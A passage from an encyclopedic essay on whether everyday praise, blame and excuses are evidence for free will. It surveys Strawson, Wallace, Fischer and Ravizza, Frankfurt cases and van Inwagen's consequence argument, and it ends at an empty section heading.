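# Moral practice as evidence for free will, and whether a world without free will would look the same

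## What the two questions ask

Free will is the control over their actions that people need to be morally responsible for them. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what this control consists of and whether anybody has it. The best-known part of the dispute concerns determinism, roughly the idea that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Another question in the dispute is whether the everyday practice of praising, blaming and excusing people is evidence that they have free will. A related question is whether there could be a world where nobody has free will but everybody behaves exactly as people do here.

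*Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025), illustrates this familiar practice with the case of Henry, who promised to feed a friend's cat over the holidays but didn't, and the cat starved. The friend blames him. In another version, Henry returns from West Africa carrying an unknown virus that is harmless to people but leaves cats unable to digest food, and he unknowingly infects the cat. His actions again help to cause the cat's death, but nobody would call it his fault.

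Before blaming Henry for the broken promise, a reasonable friend checks whether he had the wrong dates, was ill or had been threatened. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) lists everyday pleas that answer such questions ("He didn't know", "It was the only way", "He's only a child"). Strawson thought these pleas matter because people attach great importance to the attitudes that others show towards them. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not.

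None of these pleas mentions physics, and the friend never asks whether the state of the universe before Henry's birth determined that the cat would go hungry. Perhaps responsibility does not depend on the answer, or perhaps people take one answer for granted and so never think to ask.

### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted gets his beer. That sounds much more alarming than saying that Ted is a bit thirsty and has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one, because thirst and pleasant memories look like his own reasons, unlike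 the state of the world in 1900.

Determinism differs from fatalism, though people easily confuse them. A fatalist thinks that certain things will happen no matter what anybody does. Under determinism, Ted's thirst and his decision are among the causes of what happens, and without them the beer would stay in the fridge. Determinism also doesn't mean that anyone could predict what Ted will do. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and the calculation may be beyond any finite predictor inside the world.

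People disagree about whether our world is deterministic, and even about whether anyone could find out. The answer may also matter less than it seems. Suppose that deterministic laws hold everywhere, except that once every thousand years a particle appears spontaneously somewhere in a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is then strictly false, but anyone who worried about Ted's freedom should worry just as much as before.

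The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two forms of the worry about determinism. The first is about alternatives. A voter seems able to choose either of two candidates, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one choice. The second is about the source of actions. People take themselves to be the source of their reaching for a cup of coffee, but not of their heartbeat. Yet if determinism is true, conditions that held long before they were born were already sufficient for both.

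### Two definitions of free will

Van Inwagen observes that in ordinary speech, saying Sally signed a contract "of her own free will" means only that nobody threatened her with bad consequences if she refused. Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that people have this kind of freedom. Philosophers mean something more by "free will", and they don't all mean the same thing.

Some philosophers define free will as the ability to do otherwise. Van Inwagen recalls that students in the 1960s learned to call an act free if the person who did it could have done otherwise. He now prefers "was able to", because "could have" sometimes means only "might have", as when we say that a careless remark to the press could have ended a colleague's career. Other philosophers define free will as the control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that control turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's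 *Free Will* (2002) lists Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Alfred Mele among them.

Van Inwagen thinks it is pointless to ask which definition of "free will" is correct, because he thinks there is no shared concept for either to capture. He would rather drop the phrase and ask two separate questions. If determinism is true, is a person deliberating between two courses of action ever able to take either one? And if nobody ever has that ability, is anything ever anybody's fault?

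This division shows why the definition of free will matters when moral practice is the evidence. If free will is the ability to do otherwise, facts about blame bear on it only through a further premise, that people are at fault only if they were at some point able to act differently. Van Inwagen defends a premise of this kind, but many philosophers reject it, and they can accept that Henry is to blame while leaving open whether he was able to stay at home. If free will is instead the control that responsibility requires, no such premise is needed. Anyone who is responsible for anything has free will, and evidence for either is evidence for the other. This second definition suits the two questions better, though it settles neither. Someone who doubts that Henry has free will in this sense doubts that he is responsible, and the control that responsibility requires may still turn out to include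 the ability to do otherwise.

"Responsible" also needs a definition. The friend might scold Henry so that he will be more reliable next year, and this could be sensible even if Henry didn't deserve it at all. The dispute is about a stronger sense of responsibility, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom named basic desert. In this sense, people deserve praise or blame simply for what they knowingly did, apart from any good that praising or blaming them would do. One way to isolate this sense, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), is to imagine an all-knowing judge who decides how to treat people after their deaths, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anybody. If it would still be right to treat Henry even slightly worse than a friend who kept the promise, only basic desert could justify it.

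### The positions

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. A compatibilist can say that Henry was to blame even if the distant past determined that he would neglect the cat, because he knew what he had promised, nobody stopped him, and he would have kept his promise given a strong enough reason. Many compatibilists base their theories on that last point, which they call reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Some compatibilists argue that Henry was able to feed the cat even if determinism is true, while others argue that he could be to blame without having been able to feed it.

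Incompatibilists hold that nobody could have free will if determinism were true. In their view, if the past and the laws of nature fixed what Henry did, he lacked the control that blame requires, however clearly he was thinking. Incompatibilism leaves open whether determinism is true. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of the same name, adds to incompatibilism the claim that people do have free will. A libertarian who blames Henry is therefore committed to denying determinism, and will usually add that Henry's future was open at some point, perhaps when he made up his mind and perhaps much earlier.

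Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will, whether or not determinism is true. Gregg Caruso's reason for it, in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, is that what people do and the way they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control. A sceptic can agree that Henry broke his promise and caused the cat's death. She can ask him to explain himself and press him to apologise, to repair the friendship or improve his conduct. But she denies that he deserves blame in the basic sense. Older sceptics were mostly hard determinists, who thought that determinism is true and rules out free will. Most present-day sceptics do not base their case on physics, and many defend what Pereboom calls hard incompatibilism, the view that people lack basic desert whether the world is deterministic or indeterministic. Strawson had already noticed this position, which he attributed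 to the "genuine moral sceptic" and thought less common than the others.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, reported on PhilPeople's *Free will* page, 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards "no free will". Libertarians claim that people have free will and sceptics claim that they don't, whereas compatibilism is strictly the claim that free will is possible even if determinism is true. A compatibilist could therefore consistently think that nobody has free will, for some reason unrelated to determinism.

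### Three claims about moral practice

That gap is easy to overlook when compatibilists point out how well their theories fit the way people blame and excuse. People tend to confuse three claims here. The first is that moral practice uses a compatibilist notion of free will, meaning that people hold Henry responsible on grounds that would still hold if determinism were true. The second is that this notion is the right one, so that a person who meets its conditions really does deserve blame. The third is that people do meet those conditions.

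Any of these can fail while others hold. A sceptic may grant that people ordinarily blame one another without regard to determinism and reply that ordinary blame is therefore mistaken. Widespread mistakes of this kind have precedent. Even people with scientific training are known to have some wrong intuitions about physics, and the entry on free will in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that intuitions about metaphysics are no more trustworthy.

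Manuel Vargas is a compatibilist who thinks people's existing ideas about freedom contain a good deal of incompatibilism, according to a review of his book *Building Better Beings* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He therefore distinguishes diagnosing the commitments people have from prescribing the ones they ought to have. On his view, a compatibilist theory can be the right one to adopt even if it does not accurately describe what people now think.

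Even if compatibilists are right about what free will is, people might not have it. Some social psychologists argue that people often cannot detect the causes of their own decisions and would disown those causes if they knew them. If that were true of most decisions, it would be doubtful that those decisions respond to reasons in the way compatibilists require, whether or not determinism is true. The evidence is disputed; measures of implicit bias, for instance, predict behaviour poorly. This dispute is about human psychology, so agreeing on what "free will" means would not settle it.

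Shaun Nichols (2009), in *How can psychology contribute to the free will debate?*, draws a related distinction between descriptive, substantive and prescriptive projects. The descriptive project is to find out what people think about agency and responsibility, and the substantive project is to determine whether they are right. The prescriptive project is to decide whether to keep, revise or abandon the practice of holding people responsible. A society might decide to keep blaming people because blame is useful, even after concluding that nobody deserves it.

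Observations of how people assign blame are direct evidence about which notion of control moral practice uses. An argument from moral practice to free will needs further premises to show that people actually have that control.

### How the two questions connect

Suppose people in a world without free will would praise, blame and excuse one another just as we do. They would ask whether a wrongdoer had been threatened or was ill, accept the same excuses, and feel the same resentment. Then we could not tell from our own moral practice whether we have free will, just as we could not tell whether a house is on fire from a smoke alarm that sounds as often without a fire as with one.

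That argument depends on the claim that a world without free will would look the same, not just that it could. Footprints in snow are good evidence that somebody walked past, even though someone could have faked them with boots on sticks. Likewise, our moral practice can still be evidence for free will even if we can coherently describe a world that has the practice but no free will. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable the practice is with free will and how probable it is without it, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio.

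Whether anyone can coherently describe a world that lacks free will but looks the same as ours depends partly on what free will is. If the control it requires is a capacity that people display whenever they weigh reasons and act on them, it is hard to see how everyone could behave as they do without it. If that control depends on something behaviour need not reveal, such as whether the future was open at the moment of choice, such a world seems much easier to describe.

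"Deterministic world" and "world without free will" are different descriptions, and compatibilists deny that the first implies the second. We therefore can't simply assume that a deterministic copy of our world, with the same people doing the same things under laws that fix all of it, would lack free will. Compatibilists think Henry's counterpart in that copy, who has the same capacities and reasons as Henry, has as much free will as he does. They can also describe deterministic worlds without free will, such as one where everyone acts under irresistible compulsions, but they would attribute the lack of free will to the compulsions.

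An indeterministic world need not contain free will. Libertarians accept this, because chance in the wrong place, such as a stray particle that appears once in a thousand years, gives nobody control. Hard incompatibilists argue that the indeterminism in the most plausible libertarian theories does not provide control either. They believe that people in our world lack free will, so they do not need to imagine another world where people behave the same way without it. But they cannot simply offer our world as an example to a compatibilist or a libertarian, because the three disagree about whether people here have free will.

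## The compatibilist case from praise, blame and excuses

Imagine two killers in a deterministic world, where the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything people do. Smith has a brain tumour that causes sudden fits of rage, and he kills a neighbour during one of them. Jones calmly considers for a week whether to poison his uncle for an inheritance, then does it. Most people would blame Jones, but would pity Smith and want a surgeon to operate on him. Determinism can't explain this difference, because it applies equally to both men. Compatibilists who argue from moral practice start from such contrasts and try to work out what people are responding to.

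### Resentment and its limits

One older answer is that blame and punishment are useful against people like Jones, whom the threat of prison might deter, but useless against fits of rage. Strawson called the compatibilists who argued this way "optimists". Their opponents, the "pessimists", objected that usefulness is the wrong sort of reason, because it leaves out the thought that Jones deserves blame. They thought that only the falsity of determinism could supply what was missing. Strawson agreed that something was missing but thought that ordinary human feelings could supply it.

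He called these feelings the reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show. If the uncle survives the poison, he will resent what Jones did. Strangers who read about it will feel indignation on his behalf, and Jones may one day feel guilt. All three feelings rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable goodwill. Strawson thought the three are connected in human nature, and that a man who resented every wrong against himself but never felt indignant for anyone else would be a kind of moral solipsist.

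A plea can remove resentment in two ways. An excuse shows that a particular injury did not express ill will. If Jones had given his uncle poison because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, his uncle would have no reason to resent him, but people could still thank or resent Jones for other things. An exemption changes how people see the person. Strawson's examples include young children, people with severe mental illness, and people who are briefly "not themselves", such as someone acting under hypnotic suggestion. Smith is also exempt, at least during his rages.

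People tend to see someone who is exempt as a person to treat, manage or avoid, which Strawson called taking the objective attitude. They may fear or pity him, but they do not resent him or feel grateful to him, and although they may fight him, they cannot really quarrel with him. People can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, to escape the strain of a difficult relationship, to settle a policy or out of curiosity. Strawson therefore asked whether accepting determinism could or should lead people to take it towards everyone, all the time.

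### Strawson's two claims about determinism

He first claims that determinism gives no reason to do so. Determinism does not imply that everyone who causes harm does it by accident, in ignorance or for an acceptable reason. Having causes does not make Jones's week of planning an accident, for example. If everyone who caused harm had such an excuse, the world would be one of universal goodwill, not merely a deterministic one.

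Strawson dealt with exemptions more quickly, and admitted that his argument might seem too easy. He said that no consistent thesis could imply that everybody is abnormal, which is true if "abnormal" means unusual. But Smith's tumour exempts him because of what it prevents him from doing, and it would still exempt him if an epidemic gave everybody the same tumour. An incompatibilist can ask whether determinism leaves everybody incapable in some way that matters, and the fact that most people are normal does not answer that question.

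His examples of people who move in or out of the range of blame are more persuasive. Children become responsible gradually, and parents half-blame a six-year-old. Nobody thinks children's behaviour gradually stops being determined as they grow up, since determinism either applies to a piece of behaviour or doesn't. A psychoanalyst who restores a patient's freedom makes the patient's behaviour intelligible in terms of conscious purposes, but causal laws still govern it. Similarly, a surgeon who removes Smith's tumour makes him answerable for what he does next, though determinism still applies to all of it. These examples are good evidence that people don't normally suspend blame because of beliefs about determinism, but they leave open whether such a belief ought to make people suspend it.

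Strawson's second claim is that people could not give up the reactive attitudes wholesale. He found the idea practically inconceivable, though not self-contradictory, because to have ordinary relationships with people just is to be open to resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings. He expected the objection that the real question is whether these attitudes are rational, and he gave two answers. First, people can criticise a particular resentment, but the whole framework of attitudes neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compared it to learning from experience, which people can refine but never chose and could not abandon. Second, if people could somehow choose whether to keep the framework, the rational way to decide would be to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

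Neither answer shows that Jones deserves blame. Two lines can be equal even if people can't stop seeing them as unequal. And someone could agree that life without resentment would be bleak but still wonder whether Jones deserves to be resented. Strawson did, however, ask his opponents a good question. If determinism would make it rational to give up these attitudes, how would the falsity of determinism make it rational to keep them? He thought nobody had ever explained this intelligibly.

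### Could determinism be a universal excuse?

R. Jay Wallace's *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) develops Strawson's argument around fairness. Wallace limits the reactive attitudes to resentment, indignation and guilt, which all arise from the belief that someone has broken a moral demand. To hold someone responsible is to believe that one of these emotions would be appropriate if they did wrong, whether or not one feels it. A person is responsible if it is fair to hold them responsible. Incompatibilists must then claim that this is unfair unless the person could have acted differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. Wallace concludes that we don't need any such principle to explain the pleas that people accept.

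In his review of the book, John Martin Fischer (1996) sets out Wallace's alternative explanation. Excuses work by showing that the person made no choice that violated a moral obligation, and it is plainly unfair to blame people who have done nothing wrong. Exemptions work by showing that the person lacks the powers of "reflective self-control", which are the abilities to grasp moral reasons and to control one's behaviour in light of them. Determinism does not imply that Jones made no wrongful choice or that he lacked these powers. *Practical Compatibilism and Ultimacy Pessimism* summarises the view as holding that no accepted excuse or exemption generalises into anything like determinism.

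Incompatibilists think these excuses work because the person could not have done otherwise. If determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise, so anyone who accepts the excuses should, to be consistent, excuse every wrongdoer. This "generalisation" argument depends on which principle best explains the excuses, and different principles explain different ones.

Coercion is a problem for the argument. A bank clerk who hands over cash at gunpoint does have a choice, since some clerks refuse, even though people say she had none. She has an excuse because nobody could reasonably expect her to die for the bank's money. If the robber had ordered her to shoot ten customers, many people would no longer think the threat a sufficient excuse, although she would still have the same options, to obey or die. The excuse depends on what people can reasonably demand of someone who is frightened, and determinism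 has no bearing on that. Physical force is different, because someone who treads on your hand when a stranger shoves him really can't help it. But he also doesn't choose to tread on it, so Wallace and the incompatibilists can both explain why he is not to blame.

The excuse of ignorance doesn't generalise easily either. Henry, who infected his friend's cat with a virus he didn't know he carried, could have stayed away from the cat, so he isn't excused by a lack of alternatives. Careless ignorance gives incompatibilists a better argument. A doctor who never asks about allergies is to blame when a patient reacts badly to a drug, but a doctor whose patient lied about them is not. The obvious difference is that the careless doctor could have found out, so ability matters here. But "could have found out" may mean only that a reasonably careful doctor would have done so, which can be true in a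 deterministic world. In any case, determinism doesn't make people ignorant. Jones knew exactly what the poison would do, so ignorance wouldn't excuse him even if determinism were true.

Mental illness gives incompatibilists their strongest case. Someone with a severe compulsion may know that what she is doing is wrong and choose to do it, yet people still exempt her on the grounds that she can't help it. A natural explanation is that it's unfair to demand what a person cannot do. But if determinism is true, there is also a sense in which Jones could not have spared his uncle.

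Wallace answers that responsibility requires only the general powers of reflective self-control, not the opportunity to use them on a particular occasion. A pianist does not lose the ability to play when someone locks her out of the concert hall. Jones likewise had the power to reflect and restrain himself, even if determinism ensured that he wouldn't use it. But nobody would blame the pianist for missing the concert. Fischer, who is not an incompatibilist, raises a similar difficulty about hypnosis. Wallace suggests that hypnosis removes responsibility by disengaging people from their powers of self-control. Fischer asks why determinism doesn't do the same to anyone who acts without reflecting. Wallace has conceded that such a person may have been unable to exercise those powers at the time.

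So coercion and ignorance favour Wallace's explanation, while mental illness is harder to settle. A compatibilist can say that Smith is exempt because he lacked a general capacity, and an incompatibilist can say it is because he had no alternative. Both explanations fit the way people treat Smith. They have different implications for a healthy adult whom everyone knows to live in a deterministic world. There are no agreed examples of such a person in everyday life, though researchers have described some to people in surveys.

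### Reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), look for the difference between Smith and Jones in the process that actually produced each killing, which they call the mechanism. It might be ordinary deliberation, a habit or a rage caused by a tumour. To test a mechanism, we imagine the same kind of mechanism operating when the person has a strong reason to act differently, and ask whether the person would recognise that reason and act on it.

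They set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to others. But there only has to be one imagined situation in which the mechanism leads the person to act differently because of a sufficient reason to do so. The standard for action is low because weak-willed people, who often see what they should do and don't do it, are still to blame.

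Jones meets both standards. He understood that his uncle's life mattered, and he would have put the poison away if his uncle had changed his will. Smith, in his rage, would have carried on even with a police officer in the room. This difference is real even though determinism is true. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 15 degrees would have left it off at 25 because of how it works, even if the past and the laws of nature made it certain that the room would be at 15. Similarly, whether Jones would have responded to other reasons depends on what he would have done in slightly different circumstances, while determinism concerns what he would do in exactly the same ones.

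The low standard for action seems to count too many people as responsible. Alfred Mele describes a man with agoraphobia who would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run out if the house caught fire. He can act on one reason to leave, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. A compatibilist could respond by requiring the ability to act on a wider range of reasons, but would then have to say how wide. Changing the standard in this way would not require determinism to be false.

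Fischer and Ravizza require more than responsiveness to reasons. Suppose that over some months Smith's tumour instead makes him hate his neighbour but leaves his reasoning intact. He plans the killing, and would put it off if he saw a police officer. His mechanism responds to reasons, but many people would still hesitate to blame him.

Against Wallace, Fischer used a similar case in which somebody electronically implants a new value in a man's brain, along with a temporary reluctance to reflect on it. The man then deliberately does something wrong. Wallace thought that implanting a motive, like influencing someone through television or peer pressure, would not remove responsibility unless it also disabled the person's powers of self-control. Fischer replied that these powers could be intact and the man would still not seem responsible, because of how he came to act as he did.

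For this reason, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. Experience leads them to see that their choices affect the world and to accept that others may fairly resent or thank them for those choices. Jones took responsibility for his ordinary deliberation long ago, but Smith never did so for deliberation under the influence of a tumour.

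That answer works only if Smith's altered deliberation counts as a different kind of mechanism from the one he grew up with, and Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart. Their requirement also has the odd consequence that someone who had never accepted that others could fairly blame him would not be responsible for anything, however carefully he planned his crimes. Sceptics also raise cases in which a manipulator arranges a person's whole history, but these are better discussed with the sceptics' own argument.

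### Why open alternatives may not be needed

Even if Jones responded to reasons, an incompatibilist may insist that he was responsible only if he had a real alternative to killing his uncle. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a kind of case meant to show that responsibility doesn't require one. In *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, Fischer (1998) gives a version in which Sam, after cool deliberation, decides to kill the mayor. His friend Jack also wants the mayor dead and worries that Sam may waver, so he secretly installs a device in Sam's brain that would make him kill the mayor if he showed any sign of backing out. Sam never wavers, the device does nothing, and he shoots the mayor for his own reasons. He seems fully to blame, although he could not have avoided killing the mayor.

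The case also explains why Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism and not the whole person. With the device in place, Sam would have killed the mayor whatever reasons he had to stop. But without the device, the deliberation that actually led him to shoot could have responded to such reasons. Fischer calls this guidance control and distinguishes it from regulative control, which requires being able either to act or to refrain. He calls himself a semi-compatibilist, meaning that he thinks determinism is compatible with moral responsibility even if it rules out alternatives. Other compatibilists think that Sam kept the ability to act otherwise, and that Jack only stood ready to stop him from using it.

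Peter van Inwagen accepts that there are such cases but thinks little follows from them. He holds that people are responsible for a fact only if they could once have prevented it. In his example, a man who is supposed to take a serum by boat to a village struck by plague gets drunk and misses the boat, which then hits a rock and sinks. The man is not responsible for the villagers' deaths, apparently because he couldn't have prevented them. By the same principle, Sam may be responsible for his act of shooting, but not for the fact that the mayor is dead.

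Fischer replies with two assassins who know nothing of each other and shoot the mayor at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, and neither assassin could have stopped the other. If van Inwagen's principle is right, neither is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, and so nobody is, which is hard to believe. Fischer instead explains the serum case by saying that the process leading to the deaths was not sensitive to the man's actions, since the boat would have sunk whatever he did. He admits that he has no conclusive argument.

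Robert Kane and David Widerker developed another objection, about how Jack can know when to intervene. If an earlier sign infallibly reveals what Sam will decide, the example assumes that something already settles the decision before he makes it, and an incompatibilist need not agree that Sam is then to blame. If the sign is not infallible, Sam could still have decided otherwise. Defenders have responded with more elaborate cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear winner. Even a successful case would show only that Jones didn't need an alternative. Some incompatibilists accept this but object that, in a deterministic world, he was not the ultimate source of what he did.

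### Voluntary drunkenness

Brown gets drunk at a party and beats a stranger to death. Many drunk people still respond to reasons, and if Brown would have stopped at the sight of a police car, he can be to blame in much the same way as Jones. If he was so drunk that nothing would have stopped him, he was no more responsive to reasons during the killing than Smith, yet most people would judge him more harshly than Smith.

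Fischer and Ravizza explain this by tracing responsibility back to an earlier time. Brown was sober when he began to drink, and he could respond to reasons not to. If he should reasonably have known that drinking might lead to something like this, he can be responsible for what he did after he lost control. This explains why it matters how he got drunk. If someone spiked his lemonade, there is no earlier choice to blame him for. If he has a rare condition that makes him violent when he drinks, and he could not have known about it, he may be to blame for getting drunk but hardly for the death. If he has attacked people after drinking before, his decision to drink again looks much worse, and it would be reckless even on an evening when nobody got hurt.

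Tracing doesn't settle how much Brown is to blame compared with another guest who drank just as recklessly and fell asleep in a taxi. Incompatibilists can also object that if we trace Brown's drunken rage back to his first drink, we should go on to the causes of that drink, which in a deterministic world go back to before he was born. Compatibilists answer that they are looking for a point at which Brown could respond to reasons, and the first drink is one. Incompatibilists are looking for something that wasn't already settled before Brown existed, which a deterministic world doesn't contain.

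### From describing blame to justifying it

If this account gets all these cases right, it is a good description of what people respond to when they blame Jones, pity Smith and want to know who poured Brown's drinks. To establish that people have free will, a compatibilist must still show that they meet the conditions described and defend the harder claim that meeting them is enough to deserve blame.

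Strawson would say that nothing outside the practice could support or undermine it. Wallace offers more of an argument. He says it's unfair to blame people who did nothing wrong or who cannot grasp moral reasons. Neither is true of Jones, so anyone who still thinks it unfair to blame him needs to say why. Other philosophers argue that people like Jones are standard examples of what "free will" means, so there is little left to prove. Their argument depends on how words get their meaning.

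Sceptics can reply to Wallace that Jones's character and circumstances were ultimately beyond his control. No accepted excuse mentions this in general terms, but people sometimes seem to respond to something like it. Strawson himself noted that seeing someone as "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" tends to weaken resentment. If we learn that Jones grew up with a father who beat him and taught him that killing was just business, many of us will soften. A compatibilist will explain this by saying that such a childhood damaged his capacity to recognise moral reasons, while a sceptic will say that it reminds us that he did not make himself, which is equally true of people with happy childhoods.

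## The libertarian case from moral responsibility to free will

Strawson thought that people could go on blaming one another whatever physicists discovered about determinism. Peter van Inwagen starts from the same practice and draws a conclusion about physics. His argument, which he developed most fully in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the things that happen are somebody's fault.
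2. If something is a person's fault, that person was at some time able to act otherwise.
3. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to act otherwise.
4. So people have sometimes been able to act otherwise, and determinism is false.

If the argument works, moral practice supports a kind of free will that nobody could have in a deterministic world, whichever of the two definitions of "free will" we use. When Henry's friend blames him for her cat's death, she may never have thought about determinism, but she would still be committed to its being false, much as someone who says that the cat died on Tuesday is committed to saying that it was alive on Monday.

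Van Inwagen offers little argument for the first premise. He points out that if nothing is anybody's fault, nobody is to blame for the Holocaust or the Atlantic slave trade, and he expects people to find this very hard to believe. Sceptics believe it, at least where basic desert is concerned. Van Inwagen and compatibilists disagree mostly about the other two premises.

### Does fault require the ability to do otherwise?

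Van Inwagen's 2025 defence of the second premise depends on what makes advice correct. Suppose Henry has promised to feed the cat but is then invited to spend the week with the president at Camp David. He asks an adviser what to do. If the cat's death would be his fault, then he should stay and feed it, and "You should feed the cat" is the right answer. But that answer can be right only if he is able to feed the cat. If a man has a couple of hundred dollars and wants to take a friend to dinner tonight, telling him to take her to the best restaurant in Paris doesn't help, because he can't do it. So if Henry doesn't feed the cat and its death is his fault, he was able to feed it, which means he was able to act otherwise.

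The person need not still have had the ability when he acted, just as Brown's responsibility for his drunken violence could trace back to his first drink. In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen holds a middle-aged politician responsible for the harm done by bribes he can no longer refuse, because he was free when he made the choices that corrupted him.

Van Inwagen also thinks cases like that of Sam, who shot the mayor but had a device in his brain that would have stopped him from backing out, don't refute his argument. Suppose a neurosurgeon called Nellie wants Henry to go to Camp David, and would reverse his decision if he decided to stay at home. He decides to go, so she does nothing. Van Inwagen says an adviser who knew about Nellie could not correctly tell Henry to stay, and concludes that it isn't true that Henry should have stayed.

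This moves quickly from the "should" of advice to the "should have" of blame. Advice helps people choose among the options they have, while blame compares what they did with what others could expect of them. Van Inwagen answers this objection by saying that if the two kinds of "should" were different, a newspaper's ethics columnist could be right to recommend something that a correct moral principle forbids. But the objection doesn't imply that. If Henry can't stay at home, his adviser may simply have nothing to recommend, while the principle that people should keep their promises still gives his friend grounds for complaint. She probably wouldn't forgive him if she learned about Nellie, since he didn't know about Nellie and went because he wanted to. Van Inwagen could reply that it is Henry's decision that she can't forgive, and that Nellie left him able to decide to stay, if only for a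 moment.

A compatibilist can also accept the whole argument about advice and ask what "able" means in it. The man with two hundred dollars would fail to get to Paris tonight however hard he tried, and with Nellie watching, Henry would fail to stay at home. Without Nellie, even if determinism is true and Henry will go, he would stay if he took the advice, and the cat would live. An adviser who knew he would go would expect him to ignore her, but she might expect the same of any selfish man, and her advice would still be right.

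So advice seems to require only that Henry would succeed if he decided to stay. That can't be a full definition of "able", because someone with a severe phobia might succeed in touching a spider if she decided to, yet be unable to decide to. In his 1986 review of *An Essay on Free Will*, Robert Audi largely agrees with van Inwagen that such "if" definitions fail, but notes that compatibilists don't need one. The cases of advice still don't show that fault requires being able to act otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were, so van Inwagen needs a separate argument to connect ability with determinism.

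### The consequence argument

Fischer's chapter in *Free Will and Theism* (2016) uses the example of Wilson, who mows his lawn on Wednesday afternoon, to set out what van Inwagen named the consequence argument. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world on Monday, together with the laws of nature, entails that Wilson mows on Wednesday. On Wednesday morning he can do nothing about what happened on Monday, and he can never do anything about the laws. It seems to follow that he can do nothing about mowing the lawn.

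That last step uses a principle about powerlessness. Let N(p) mean that p is true and that Wilson, on Wednesday morning, is not free to do anything such that, if he did it, p would be false. The principle of the transfer of powerlessness is then:

If N(p) and N(if p then q), then N(q).

This looks right in ordinary cases. If a traveller can do nothing about a storm, and can do nothing about the fact that the ferry won't sail if there is a storm, she can do nothing about the ferry's staying in port. Let b be the state of the world on Monday and m the fact that Wilson mows. The argument is:

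1. N(b), because nobody has power over the past.
2. N(if b then m), because under determinism this follows from the laws, and nobody has power over the laws.
3. So N(m), by the transfer principle.

The argument does not depend on Wilson being ill or under threat. The original version, in van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), concerns a judge who would spare a condemned man by raising his hand. Nobody has tied the judge up, drugged him or put pressure on him, and he keeps his hand down after calm deliberation. Van Inwagen concludes that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

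To show that nobody has power over the laws of nature, van Inwagen imagines a physicist who can build an accelerator that would send protons faster than light. Suppose she never builds it, and nothing ever travels faster than light. "Nothing travels faster than light" would then be true, but it would not be a law, because she could have made it false and no one can make a law false.

The main compatibilist reply is that Wilson was able to leave the lawn alone, and that if he had, the world would already have been different on Monday. Audi distinguishes this ability from power over the past. Nobody can do anything that would change the past, but Wilson may still be able to do something such that, if he did it, the past would have been different. Similarly, if a punctual commuter were still on the platform at nine, her 8.40 train would have been late, but her standing there wouldn't have caused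 the delay.

The definition of N(b) rules out both kinds of ability, so a compatibilist can reject the argument's first step while agreeing that nobody can affect the past. Van Inwagen finds this incredible. He imagines a prisoner in a deterministic world who will not escape. Any future in which she escapes must break with the past, or have a different past all the way back to the Big Bang, or have different laws, and he thinks it obvious that she can't get herself into any such future. The commuter example is little help to compatibilists here, because she could also have stayed on the platform by letting a punctual train leave without her, whereas Wilson had no way of leaving the lawn alone that was consistent with what had already happened.

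Audi answers by looking at how people decide whether someone had a choice. If a man reveals a secret he promised to keep, they ask whether anyone forced him and what he feared would happen if he stayed silent, not about events before there were people. Perhaps "he had no choice" means something different in the two cases. If so, the transfer principle may not apply to both. Audi still thinks a compatibilist who feels no challenge from the principle is "simply shallow". His reply stops the consequence argument from being a proof, but compatibilists must accept that Wilson was able to do something that the past and the laws together ruled out. Fischer finds the argument highly plausible, but on his own theory Wilson can be responsible even if the argument succeeds.

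Van Inwagen also concludes from the principles behind the argument that free choices are rare. He thinks that someone who sees clearly decisive reasons for one option cannot take another, and that a person who answers the telephone without thinking could not have let it ring. People choose freely, in his view, only when they have deliberated and found no obvious answer. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism".

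Van Inwagen can still trace responsibility back to the rare free choices, but this makes his theory fit moral practice less well. Henry's friend asks whether Henry was ill or had the wrong dates, but not whether he was once torn over a choice that made him the sort of person who forgets a cat. If blame is fair only when there was such a choice, people usually blame without checking whether there was one.

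### If physicists established determinism

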